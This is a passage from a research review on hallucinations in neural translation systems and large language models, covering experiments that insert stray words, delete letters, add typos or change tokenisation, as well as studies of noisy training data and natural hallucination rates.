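Only the first verdict is right. "Mike departed from Leeds Monday" is a correct paraphrase, but it shares no word pair with the first translation, so it scores zero unless the software smooths zero counts. "On Monday Mike left Paris" passes easily even though "Paris" is hallucinated.

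The test can miss hallucinations in long sentences because unrelated sentences can share a word pair. If two unrelated sentences of 20 words have only "of the" and a comma in common, the score is 0.014, and the test doesn't detect the hallucination. False alarms are rarer, though, because two correct translations of a long sentence will nearly always share some word pairs.

Researchers choose the cut-offs, which differ between papers. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a version of the test that uses ordinary BLEU and cut-offs of 0.20 and 0.03. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.30 and 0.03, which were set after checking translations by hand. It also excludes outputs that mostly copy the source, which have almost no overlap with a real translation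 but are a different kind of failure.

### How often one word was enough

Lee and colleagues mainly tested a small version of GNMT, the recurrent network behind Google's translation service at the time, on German-to-English sentences from a 2016 translation competition. With greedy decoding, they could make the model hallucinate on 73% of the sentences. The figure was 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and outputs the one with the highest overall score. A larger vocabulary also reduced hallucination. A very small Transformer with two layers hallucinated on about 15% of the sentences, although its translations were slightly worse overall.

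The outputs took four forms: fluent text unrelated to the source, repetitive text, text left largely in German, and text that broke off early. Raunak and colleagues later dropped the last two from their classification, so the usual scheme has only detached and oscillatory output.

The 73% is most likely the share of sentences for which at least one of many insertions caused a hallucination. The researchers drew tokens from the 100 most common, the 100 least common, 100 others and punctuation, and put them at the beginning of the sentence, at the end, just before the end or at a random place in the middle. Raunak and colleagues give pseudocode for the procedure that counts a sentence if any one of the tokens causes a hallucination. They list three changes they made to the original procedure, and this way of counting is not among them, so the original experiment probably used it too.

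The share of sentences with at least one hallucination can be high even if each insertion rarely causes one. If a sentence went through 300 insertions, each with an independent 0.44% chance of causing a hallucination, 73% of sentences would produce at least one. Real insertions are not independent, because some sentences are much more fragile than others, but the share of sentences still clearly overstates the risk from any one stray word.

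Xu and colleagues tried only one random token at the start of each of 50,000 English sentences and obtained 1,307 hallucinated Chinese translations, or 2.6%. The gap between 2.6% and 73% also reflects their larger Transformer, different language pair and different cut-offs, and their inclusion of some sentences that the model already translated poorly. Randomly deleting letters produced 623 hallucinations, and randomly capitalising words produced 270. When five letters were deleted from a sentence about Republicans abroad, the model wrote that administrators may delete comments on a website.

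The evidence is inconsistent about where an inserted token is most likely to cause hallucinations. According to one passage of the online summary, insertions at the beginning cause the fewest hallucinations, but according to another, a common token at the beginning is the most reliable trigger. Raunak and colleagues, who cite the same experiments, agree with the second passage and insert tokens only at the beginning.

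### Remedies and the chaos-free network

The most successful remedy was data augmentation. Lee and colleagues doubled the training data by adding an altered copy of every sentence, and trained the model to still give the correct translation. The abstract of *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* reports that this significantly reduced hallucinations. According to *Hallucination*, however, the model mainly resisted the types of token and the positions it had seen in training. It had apparently learned to ignore certain stray words without becoming stable in general.

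The researchers also tried standard ways of making a network less dependent on details of its training data, such as randomly switching off units during training and penalising large weights. Two other remedies targeted the decoder, which writes the translation. One set the decoder's starting state to the last state of the encoder, which reads the source. The other replaced the network's recurrent cells with cells whose equations rule out chaos.

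Raunak and colleagues report that Lee and colleagues suspected that an unstable decoder caused hallucinations. But a network without chaos in its recurrent state hallucinated significantly more often than the standard model, so hallucination does not require such chaos.

This is good evidence that a translation model can hallucinate without chaos. It does not rule out chaos as a contributor in the standard model, because changing the cells changes everything the network learns, and the new network may have learned to translate less well. The abstract also reports that networks that hallucinate show signs of it in measures of decoder stability, and Raunak and colleagues call the attempts to engineer a fix inconclusive. The result fits the flip condition, because a network without chaos can still have a narrow margin between two candidates.

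### Memorised training sentences

Raunak and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that sentences a model has memorised are the most likely to produce hallucinations when perturbed. They drew on a 2020 theory by Vitaly Feldman. Language contains many rare kinds of sentence, and a model may have only one example of each. That is too little data to learn a rule, so the model has to memorise the example to do well on sentences of that kind.

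Their measure of memorisation compares models that have seen a sentence pair in training with models that have not:

mem(i) = average score on pair i with it in training − average score without it

The experiment used ten Transformers of 42 million parameters, each trained on a random 101,000 of 160,000 German-English sentence pairs. A translation's score is its overlap with the reference, and a pair's value is how much higher the models that had seen the pair scored on it than the models that had not. Only pairs that at least two models had not seen were considered. The German "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94. Models that had seen this pair translated it almost perfectly, and the others got almost nothing right. For an ordinary sentence meaning "they have the same brain, and the same EEG", the value was zero.

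They then inserted each of 30 common words at the start of the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others. The result depended on how they had scored the translations when measuring memorisation: with chrF, which measures overlap in short character sequences, with ordinary BLEU, or by an exact match of the whole sentence.

| Score used in the measure | Memorised sentences that hallucinated | Random sentences that hallucinated | Successful insertions, memorised | Successful insertions, random |
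|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

The gap between 51 and 1 did not depend on a single cut-off, since hallucinations became steadily more common as the memorisation value rose. The gap almost disappears when memorisation is measured by exact matches, probably because this score gives each model only a 0 or a 1 on each sentence, so it cannot separate a nearly perfect translation from a useless one and picks out memorised sentences badly.

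The table also shows that the hallucination rate depends heavily on whether one counts sentences or insertions. Although 51% of the sentences counted as hallucinated, the 431 insertions that caused hallucinations were about 14% of the maximum of 3,000 per set.

Raunak and colleagues also compared the decoder's attention to the source in the two sets. The attention was concentrated on fewer source tokens for memorised sentences, with an entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.70 for random ones. The last source token, usually a full stop or an end marker that carries little meaning, received 35% of the attention for memorised sentences and 25% for random ones. Earlier researchers had seen similar patterns in hallucinated translations. However, high attention to the last token is a doubtful sign of hallucination, because Xu and colleagues found that the end marker contributed slightly less to hallucinated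 translations than to sound ones.

Memorisation is a plausible cause, but the comparison does not isolate it. The most memorised sentences are also strange in other ways: several are highly repetitive, and one is a row of powers of two. If an inserted word made the model write "yum, yum, yum, yum" instead of "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", the two translations would share only commas, and the test would count a harmless change as a hallucination. A comparison with equally odd sentences that the model had not memorised would have been more convincing. All the sentences came from the training data, whereas most sentences that users enter do not. Raunak and colleagues leave the connection between memorised sentences and unfamiliar input to future work.

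### Wrong translations in the training data

Memorisation is meant to explain hallucinations under perturbation. Raunak and colleagues attributed natural hallucinations to a simpler cause, wrong translations in the training data. Khayrallah and Koehn had already found in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation* (2018) that models trained on one kind of bad data learned to copy the input instead of translating it. Training sets collected from the web contain many errors in their sentence pairs. Even the 160,000 pairs in the memorisation experiment included a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" paired with an English one about a technological problem.

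To test this, they added about 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the 160,000 ordinary ones, which made up about 12% of the new training set. They did this in four ways:

- **Unique-unique:** 21,000 different sources, each with a different unrelated translation.
- **Unique-repeat:** 21,000 different sources, which share only 21 translations, each used 1,000 times.
- **Repeat-unique:** 21 sources, each repeated 1,000 times with a different unrelated translation each time.
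- **Repeat-repeat:** 21 wrong pairs, each repeated 1,000 times.

The researchers trained one model on each mixture and one on the clean data. They checked by hand how each model translated the 21 source sentences used in the repeated patterns. The figures below are for German to English. Test BLEU measures translation quality on an ordinary test set, on a scale from 0 to 100. A dash marks a combination for which the researchers considered the count uninformative.

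| Added data | Test BLEU | Hallucinated, of 21 | Oscillatory, of 21 | Copies of a training translation, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique-unique | 33.75 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique-repeat | 33.26 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| Repeat-unique | 34.03 | – | 16 | 0 |
| Repeat-repeat | 33.89 | – | – | – |

Training on repeated translations led to output detached from the input. The unique-repeat model translated a German sentence about an unpleasant situation as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". The German sentence was not in its training data, but the model had learned to produce certain stock sentences for many different inputs.

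Repeated sources led to oscillatory output. Given the same German sentence, the repeat-unique model produced a rambling sentence about the US that kept repeating "has been in the past". Raunak and colleagues suggest that a decoder becomes unstable when it is trained to produce a thousand different translations of one source, though they did not test this. The repeat-repeat model memorized its 21 wrong translations.

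Test BLEU scores hardly changed, and three of the four models trained on bad data scored slightly higher than the one trained on clean data. A developer who looked only at these scores would not notice the problem.

The experiment is stronger than the one on memorisation because the researchers created the suspected cause themselves. Its main weakness is the small number of sentences. In the English-to-German direction, the repeat-unique model still oscillated on 10 of 21 sentences, but the unique-repeat model hallucinated on only 2, compared with 3 for the unique-unique model. The link between repeated sources and oscillation is therefore better established than the link between repeated translations and detachment. The oscillation also occurred on sentences that had appeared 1,000 times in the training data with wrong translations, so the experiment does not show that the model would also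 oscillate on new input.

### When models train on each other's output

Developers often use one translation model to make training data for another. In knowledge distillation, a new model learns from the old model's translations instead of human ones. In back-translation, a model that translates in the opposite direction turns ordinary text in the target language into artificial source sentences. Raunak and colleagues checked whether these methods increase hallucinations.

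There were too many translations to read, so the researchers estimated the number of hallucinations automatically. They counted a translation as a hallucination only if it was among the 1% least similar to its source. It also had to either repeat a four-word phrase noticeably more often than the source repeated any, or be a translation the model had given for several different sources.

The original human translations contained 41 suspicious cases. Distillation raised this to 120 with the clean model and 688 with the unique-repeat model. The other three models produced between 119 and 136, so most of their increase came from distillation itself.

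For back-translation, Raunak and colleagues ran a million English sentences through the models. The unique-repeat model produced 7,280 suspicious cases and the unique-unique model 5,009, whereas the other two models trained on bad data produced 3 and 12. They report no figure for the clean model. Each count could not have exceeded 10,000, because it covers only the least similar 1%, and they note that this method misses many oscillatory outputs. They showed that faulty training data leads to more faulty data, but they did not train new models on it to measure how much it harms them.

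### Unknown words

Older translation systems replace anything missing from their vocabulary with a placeholder, the unknown token. Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) noticed in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* that a Romanian-to-English model often hallucinated on sentences that contained this token. Even a quotation mark could be missing from the model's vocabulary and be replaced by the token.

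To check that the token was the cause, they took 200 sentences that the model had translated well and inserted either the unknown token or the common Romanian word "e" ("is") at the same positions. The unknown token changed the translations far more. It did more damage near the start of the sentence than towards the end, which agrees with Raunak and colleagues' choice of the first position.

An Estonian-to-English model was much more robust, with an overlap of at least 50 BLEU points between its altered and original translations, compared with 30 for the Romanian model. The Romanian model was trained on noisier data, so the comparison fits the idea that bad training data makes a model fragile, but the two models also translate from different languages. The experiment measured average overlap and did not count hallucinations. Unknown tokens are now a rare trigger, because the vocabularies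 of current language models can represent almost any text with small pieces.

### Deleted letters and words

An inserted word gives the model something misleading to translate. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, did the reverse and removed a single character or word. They trained Transformers to translate between English and Chinese on one million or ten million sentences from United Nations documents. These models read text character by character. The researchers took sentences that a model translated well, with a BLEU score above 0.5, and deleted every character in turn, then every word in turn. When the score fell below 0.1, they read the translation and sorted it into one of four groups:

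- **Word changing:** without the "l" in "health", "occupational health" became "occupational ethics".
- **Inability:** the model copied English instead of translating. Without one space, "Christian Peace Action Groups" became "Christian Peaction Groups".
- **Missing parts:** without the first letter of "Residential", the model translated only "services for children".
- **Irrelevant:** without the first letter of "Maternal breastfeeding", the model wrote about funding for UN peacekeeping.

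They counted the last three groups as severe. Severe errors were rare, ranging from 1 in 14,031 character deletions (0.007%) to 8 in 2,521 word deletions (0.32%). Word deletions generally caused more of them, but are a less clean test because deleting a whole word can change what a correct translation should contain. A human reader can still tell the intended meaning when only a letter is missing.

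One result connects these errors to the training data. The smaller English-to-Chinese model copied English in 10 cases after character deletions. Shi and colleagues suspected that it had learned this from Chinese training sentences that contained untranslated English names. When they removed every training pair with English letters on the Chinese side and retrained the model, the copying disappeared. The typos had triggered a behavior that the model learned from its training data.

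### Comparing the rates

The rates in these experiments differ by a factor of thousands, partly because some are per sentence and others are per individual change. The table gives both rates where the data allow it.

| Experiment | Changes tried per sentence | Share of sentences | Share of single changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, recurrent model with greedy decoding | Many insertions | 73% | Unknown |
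| Raunak and colleagues, memorised sentences | 30 insertions | 51% | About 14% |
| Raunak and colleagues, random sentences | 30 insertions | 1% | About 0.03% |
| Xu and colleagues, English to Chinese | 1 insertion | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Shi and colleagues, smaller English-to-Chinese model | Every character deleted in turn | At most 5% | 0.12% |

Even the last column cannot be used to rank the models fairly, because the cut-offs differ and only Shi and colleagues read the flagged translations before counting them. They found that a low overlap score does not always mean a severe error. For the smaller English-to-Chinese model, character deletions produced 96 translations with very low scores, but only 18 contained a severe error and only 3 had nothing to do with the source.

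The other 78 belonged to the word-changing group, which Shi and colleagues did not count as severe. These may be the most interesting cases for word-level hallucination, because "ethics" in place of "health" is a single unsupported word in an otherwise sensible phrase. The tests detected them only because the phrases were short. In a 30-word sentence, one such error would barely lower the score, and none of these tests would have flagged it. Comparing the two translations word by word would find the changed word, but someone would still have to check it against the source.

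## Experiments that add typos and stray words to prompts for large language models

Researchers usually test large language models by taking a benchmark (a set of questions with an answer key), altering the questions slightly and counting how many answers become wrong. This method is easy to apply on a large scale, and researchers have used it on far newer models than the translation systems in the previous section. But a wrong answer does not necessarily contain a hallucinated word, and almost none of these studies examined the individual words in the outputs.

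### Typos, spaces and quotation marks in benchmark questions

The broadest test is *Brittlebench*, by Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2026, last revised in October). It tested eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, covering subjects from school science to logic, with four types of change to the questions. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Type of change | Examples | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
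|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, missing function words, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.49 | 9.32 | 9.42 |
| Padding | Five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 | 21.61 |
| Augmentation | A persona for the model, an emotional plea, an added explanation | 1.56 | 4.75 | 14.78 |
| Paraphrase | New wording written by GPT-4o | 0.38 | 5.66 | 0.00 |

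Each figure is the gap, in percentage points, between a model's average score on the original questions and its score under the most harmful change of that type. Typos were the most harmful word-level change for GPT-5. Runs of extra spaces were the most harmful for the other two models, although typos lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score almost as much. Llama got only 43.5% of the original questions right, so it lost more than a fifth of its correct answers. Claude Opus 4.5 started at 78.6% and lost about a twelfth.

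The drops varied widely between benchmarks. The 95% interval is 4 to 17 points for GPT-5 and 4 to 10 for Claude, so the figures do not show that GPT-5 is more fragile. The typos were also far denser than in ordinary typing, since the default setting gave every word a 50% chance of containing a typo.

Romanou and colleagues count a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. They had GPT-5 judge 2,400 questions with the four riskiest changes, and it found only five that had lost something essential. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94% of cases. A change can fail the test by altering a question's logic, for example by splitting the phrase "greater than".

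*perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM tool that applies similar changes, reports a much lower figure. A model compared the texts before and after each change and judged that 74% of the word-level changes kept the meaning. The sets of changes differ, but part of the gap probably comes from what the judge was asked, because a garbled sentence can still be answerable.

Developers use benchmarks to rank models, and a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of Meta's six open-weight test models in 63% of cases. The changes in ranking were usually moderate. Typos lowered the rank correlation from 1 to an average of 0.82. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six lowers it to 0.94, so the average corresponds to about three such swaps.

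Romanou and colleagues also used two benchmarks that require longer outputs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, word-level changes cut the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models had copied the damaged words into their code, so if a change split "number" into "numbe r" in the prompt, the program also contained "numbe r" and would not run. This is nearly the opposite of detached output, because the model faithfully reproduces a damaged source.

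### Hard questions and fragile questions

An average score can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. Tran replaced words with others that are easy to confuse with them. Around 50 answers changed in each model, but the models' scores hardly moved because about as many wrong answers became right as right answers became wrong.

Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variance of the results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

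Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures item difficulty, meaning how much questions differ in their average score across all versions. The second measures prompt sensitivity, or how much the result for the same question varies from version to version. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | Original | Typos | Padding | Paraphrase | Average | Variance |
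|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model scores 50% on every version, so comparing scores would detect no effect, even though its answers to questions 2 and 3 depend on the version. The variance of the four averages and the mean of the four variances are both 0.125. They add up to the total variance of 0.25, so prompt sensitivity accounts for half of it.

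In the real data, prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance in most open-weight models and for more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. This share can be high even when very few answers change. Suppose a model always gets 98 out of 100 questions right, and gets the other two right in half of the prompt versions. It is right 99% of the time, yet prompt sensitivity accounts for 51% of the variance, about the same as in the table.

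The share is also an upper bound. Each model answered each version only once, so any variation between runs, such as from rounding errors, counts as an effect of the prompt. And the share depends on the choice of changes, since more aggressive ones would raise it for any model.

### Reasoning and model size

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it wrote almost no working text before its answer. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat its results as a lower bound on what it could achieve with altered prompts. But more reasoning may not have helped GPT-5 much, because when they had Claude Opus 4.5 write out its reasoning, its average loss fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

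In another study, typos lowered a model's accuracy more when it used reasoning. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, with a typo in one word out of ten. Typos from neighbouring keys lowered its accuracy by 9.3 points without reasoning and by 14.7 points with it, although it had scored almost the same in both modes on clean questions. The difference is only about 20 answers out of 400, so the test needs repeating on a larger sample, but the result doesn't support the idea that reasoning removes sensitivity to typos.

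Typos tend to affect larger models less. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, swapping letters lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 28 points and that of a 70-billion-parameter model by 13 points. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports a similar trend for small models that classify short texts. Severe typos changed 16% of the decisions made by a 0.8-billion-parameter model and 6% of those made by a 9-billion-parameter model.

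The losses can also be small. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), heavy keyboard typos in French inputs lowered the scores of six models by between 0.9 and 4.0 points. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, lost less with heavy typos than with light ones.

### One word at the end of a question

In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) appended one word to each question without changing the rest, as Lee and colleagues had done with source sentences in 2018. They used 900 questions from GSM8K, the school science benchmark ARC-Easy and the academic benchmark MMLU. The added word came from one of five lists of 100 words each: polite words such as "please", random words such as "banana", and insults in three grades of toxicity. Seven models answered with a single token, chosen by greedy decoding.

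The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. The lower half comes from a repeat of the experiment in which the models could answer freely.

| Model and answer format | No added word | Polite | Random | Highly toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano, one token | 64.7 | 63.3 | 60.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one token | 59.1 | 59.9 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, one token | 24.4 | 19.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
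| GPT-5-nano, free-form | 76.2 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, free-form | 79.4 | 80.4 | 77.7 | 77.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, free-form | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 12.1 |

Random words lowered accuracy more than highly toxic ones in six of the seven models, although the paper emphasises toxicity. Gemma-2-2B was the exception, by a tiny margin. Only four models became steadily less accurate as the insults went from mild to severe. Irrelevant words are evidently disruptive whatever their tone.

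The effect mostly disappears when the models can answer freely. Of the 35 comparisons between a type of added word and no added word, only four were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance would produce about two. Of those four, the effect of random words on Qwen2.5-7B is too strong to dismiss as chance. Still, the large drops under the one-token rule are weak evidence about ordinary chat, where no such rule applies.

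A likely reason is that the appended word comes immediately before the answer. If it leads the model to start with anything other than the answer, a one-token reply is wrong, while a longer one can still reach the right answer. The one-token format was difficult even without an added word, with Gemini 2.5 Flash getting only 36% of the elementary science questions right. Zhu and colleagues allowed longer answers and found almost no harm from conversational fillers such as "um" and "you know".

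Shimgekar and colleagues also examined what the added word does inside three small models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. They drew attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to the logit of the answer. The features come from transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's computation in units that are easier to interpret. Some of these units respond to a recognisable word or topic. They labelled the quarter of features whose activity varied least across the added words "core" and the quarter whose activity varied most "variant".

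On ARC-Easy, adding a random word to the prompt raised the average activity of variant features by 155% and their influence on the answer by 55%. Adding a highly toxic word raised them by 163% and 70%. The activity of core features fell by 32% with a random word and 39% with a highly toxic one, but only the second drop was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that stray words may divert computation from stable reasoning to features that react to the wording.

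This result follows partly from the definitions. Variant features are defined as the ones that react most to the added word, and some of them simply detect it. In Gemma-2-2B, for example, one of the most active features after a random word responds to "banana" and "monkey". The definition does less to determine how much variant features influence the answer, but on MMLU random words reduced that influence. The researchers did not switch these features off to test whether the models would then answer correctly. The graphs therefore show that the stray word affects the models' internal features, but not that this causes their errors.

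### The same text in different tokens

A typo changes a word's letters and usually its tokens too. Zhu and colleagues attribute the resulting loss of accuracy mainly to the unfamiliar token fragments, which receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the original token embeddings recovered 56% of the accuracy lost to typos. Restoring only the original attention pattern lowered accuracy further, while restoring both recovered 71%. These figures are imprecise because they are based on 100 questions.

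The control experiment supports the explanation only weakly. On 500 GSM8K questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% with clean prompts, 66.2% with prompts lengthened by neutral words, 64.2% with keyboard typos and 68.2% with swapped letters. Swapped letters did less harm than neutral padding, although they broke up as many tokens as keyboard typos did. In the main experiment, with the same model, benchmark and rate of typos, the two kinds of typo lowered the score by 18 and 28 points.

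Retokenisation isolates the effect of the fragments more cleanly. It leaves every letter in place but splits the text into different tokens from the model's vocabulary, for instance "prob" and "able" where the tokeniser would normally choose "probable". The model then receives a kind of sequence that was rare or absent in its training.

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly changed how the prompts of 20 benchmarks were split into tokens. On average, Qwen2.5-7B kept 93% of its original performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73%. Qwen kept 91% even when every letter was a separate token. Zhu and colleagues tested typos on the same version of Llama 3.1 8B and four of the same benchmarks, so the table roughly compares the losses from the two kinds of change, in percentage points.

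| Benchmark | Random retokenisation | Keyboard typos in 10% of words | Swapped letters in 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 19.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 12.6 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 14.2 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 11.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 |

Random retokenisation breaks up most of the prompt, whereas the typos affected only one word in ten. Even so, scores fell by similar amounts, except on GSM8K, where typos did more damage. A misspelt word therefore probably does more harm than a correctly spelt word split into unusual pieces, which suggests that the misspelling matters as well as the unusual split. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different prompts and started from different scores.

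Results on GSM8K may also overstate the harm from typos. Zhu and colleagues found that most failures on it involved numbers damaged by typos. A typo in a number can change the correct answer, so it is not strictly a perturbation. Romanou and colleagues kept typos out of mathematical expressions for this reason.

Jain, Day and Can (2026) found the opposite in a direct comparison, reported in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*. They gave OLMo-2-7B many altered versions of each HumanEval task, and it failed more often on retokenised prompts than on prompts with typos. They suggest that visible changes lead the model to explore more solutions. A simpler explanation is that the typos did less damage because they affected only the plain-language description of each task, not the surrounding code.

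Jain and colleagues also showed that the model can read retokenised text very well. When the prompt included a retokenised copy of a passage before the passage itself, the typical probability the model gave each next token rose from about 8% to 94%. The errors on retokenised tasks are therefore unlikely to come from a failure to recognise the words.

Language models probably handle small changes in input better in English than in most other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, split prompts in 27 languages into different tokens from the usual ones. Performance fell by an average of 24% for Llama 3.1 8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokeniser already splits into many tokens.

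The retokenisation result most informative about hallucination comes from base models, which are trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues gave them prompts with every letter as a separate token. Asked for a recipe, one base model replied "I aam glade tio hear tio hear tio hear", and continued in this style. Zheng and colleagues think that base models interpret the odd tokens as misspellings and imitate them. Models trained to follow instructions also seem to interpret the tokens as misspellings, but they answer fluently because they have learned to treat the request and the reply as separate turns.

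This looks like oscillatory output, and no visible change to the prompt caused it. It is the clearest example in these experiments of a harmless change ruining the text of an answer. But the reply was not detached, since it later mentioned guests in the user's home, as the request had. The effect was also absent in instruction-tuned models, which are the kind people normally chat with.

### Wrong answers and hallucinated words

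Most of these experiments counted wrong answers to questions, and many of the answers were single letters. If a typo makes a model choose option C when B is correct, the model has selected a false statement without writing one. The wrong letter is very different from the detached translations that a single added word produced in 2018, though it could be called a hallucinated token because it is false by the answer key. It also doesn't show whether a longer answer would contain invented names or dates.

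Some answers may be marked wrong only because of their format. In Romanou and colleagues' main results, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.6% on the original questions. It scored 92% in their separate analysis of reasoning, which excluded questions where the software could not extract an answer. The gap suggests that unreadable answers, which may contain no false words, account for some of the errors, but it is not an exact measure because the two analyses may also weight the benchmarks differently.

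Counting right and wrong answers also misses changes that matter for hallucination. The score stays the same if a typo makes a model replace one wrong answer with another, or if the final answer stays right but the explanation before it now contains a false claim. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.5, and altered prompts lowered the rating by about two points out of 100. The rating covered coherence, completeness and clarity, but not whether each statement was true.

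In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared whole texts. They had GPT-2 and two small Qwen models continue Wikipedia passages with and without changes, then measured the edit distance between the two outputs on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. For the smallest GPT-2, typos in 5% of characters gave an average distance of 0.51, while synonyms for 5% of words gave 0.13. The typos affected far more words, because at that rate a five-letter word has about a 23% chance of containing at least one. Typos can therefore change much of the output, but Chan and colleagues did not check whether the new words were supported.

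As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have perturbed prompts for large language models and then labelled the words of their long answers as supported or unsupported. Separate studies have done each step. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), for example, contains more than 10,000 human-labelled hallucinated spans from several tasks, but its labels cannot show which spans a typo would have changed. No published study appears to have tested typos on a frontier model released in the second half of 2026, either. The newest frontier model in the experiments above is GPT-5.4.

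To close this gap, a study would need to collect several answers to both the original prompt and the altered one. With only one answer to each, researchers could not tell whether a new false word came from the typo or from chance.

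## Hallucinated words in systems in ordinary use

Researchers can plant a typo to show that a model is able to fail in a certain way. To find out how often it fails for its users, whose sentences may contain typos of their own or none at all, they have to check its output on unaltered input.

Hallucinations are difficult to study in ordinary use because they are rare in languages with plenty of training data. If a model hallucinates in one translation out of 5,000, a translator who reads 1,000 at random has an 82% chance of finding none. Researchers therefore either search for likely cases, which makes the true rate hard to estimate, or study conditions in which hallucinations are common.

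### Rare cases in one translation model

Guerreiro and colleagues searched for likely cases in 2022. They trained a Transformer on two thirds of 5.8 million German-English sentence pairs and kept the rest for analysis. After they had removed noisy pairs, 1.3 million examples remained, far too many to read. They ran several automatic detectors over the model's translations, took the 250 worst-scoring ones from each detector, and added 250 random ones from roughly the worst 0.4%. Professional translators then labelled the resulting 3,415 translations:

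| Label | Translations |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2,048 |
| Other translation errors | 1,073 |
| Fully detached | 118 |
| Strongly detached | 90 |
| Oscillatory | 86 |

The 294 hallucinations are 9% of the labelled translations and 0.02% of the 1.3 million. The 9% overstates the model's hallucination rate because the researchers selected suspicious cases, and the 0.02% is a minimum because the translators read fewer than three translations in a thousand. Counting single hallucinated words would also give a higher total, since the researchers classed wrong names and dates as "other errors".

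Methods from earlier experiments were of little use on this clean data. One, which counts a translation as a hallucination if its overlap with the reference is below 1%, flagged only two of the 1.3 million translations.

Many of the hallucinations were stock sentences. Vasileva and Sim, who reused part of this corpus, counted "The staff were very friendly and helpful" 104 times. Guerreiro and colleagues found 44 different fully detached translations. Only four were exact copies of training translations, but the others contained long stretches of text that appeared often in the training data.

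Guerreiro and colleagues also tested whether the model could translate the same sentences better. They took 200 suspicious translations and had the model translate each source ten more times with random parts of the network switched off. A quality-scoring program then chose the best version. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations became a third as common, although fully detached ones were the hardest to correct. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation. The result suggests that many natural hallucinations are unstable, but it does not show that a typo would have had the same effect, because the test changed the model rather than the input.

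### Large multilingual models in 2023

Guerreiro and other co-authors then examined more than 100 translation directions in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*. They tested three sizes of M2M-100, a family of translation models for 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a compact model that learned from the largest of the three. They also tested ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. These systems are now several generations old, so their hallucination rates don't describe current systems, but no later study in this section covers as many directions.

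A program counted hallucinations by flagging any translation to which the source had contributed unusually little, or which repeated a phrase far more often than the source did. The researchers set the threshold for source contribution so that only 0.02% of translations in well-resourced languages scored below it. The low rates in those languages are therefore partly a result of the method, and the differences between languages are more informative.

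In 64 translation directions into and out of English, the three M2M models hallucinated in 11% to 15% of translations on average when the other language had little training data. When it had plenty, the average never exceeded 0.025%. The medians for languages with little data were only 1.4% to 2.9%, so a few very bad directions raised the averages. In directions without English, the middle-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian to Armenian and from Afrikaans to Zulu.

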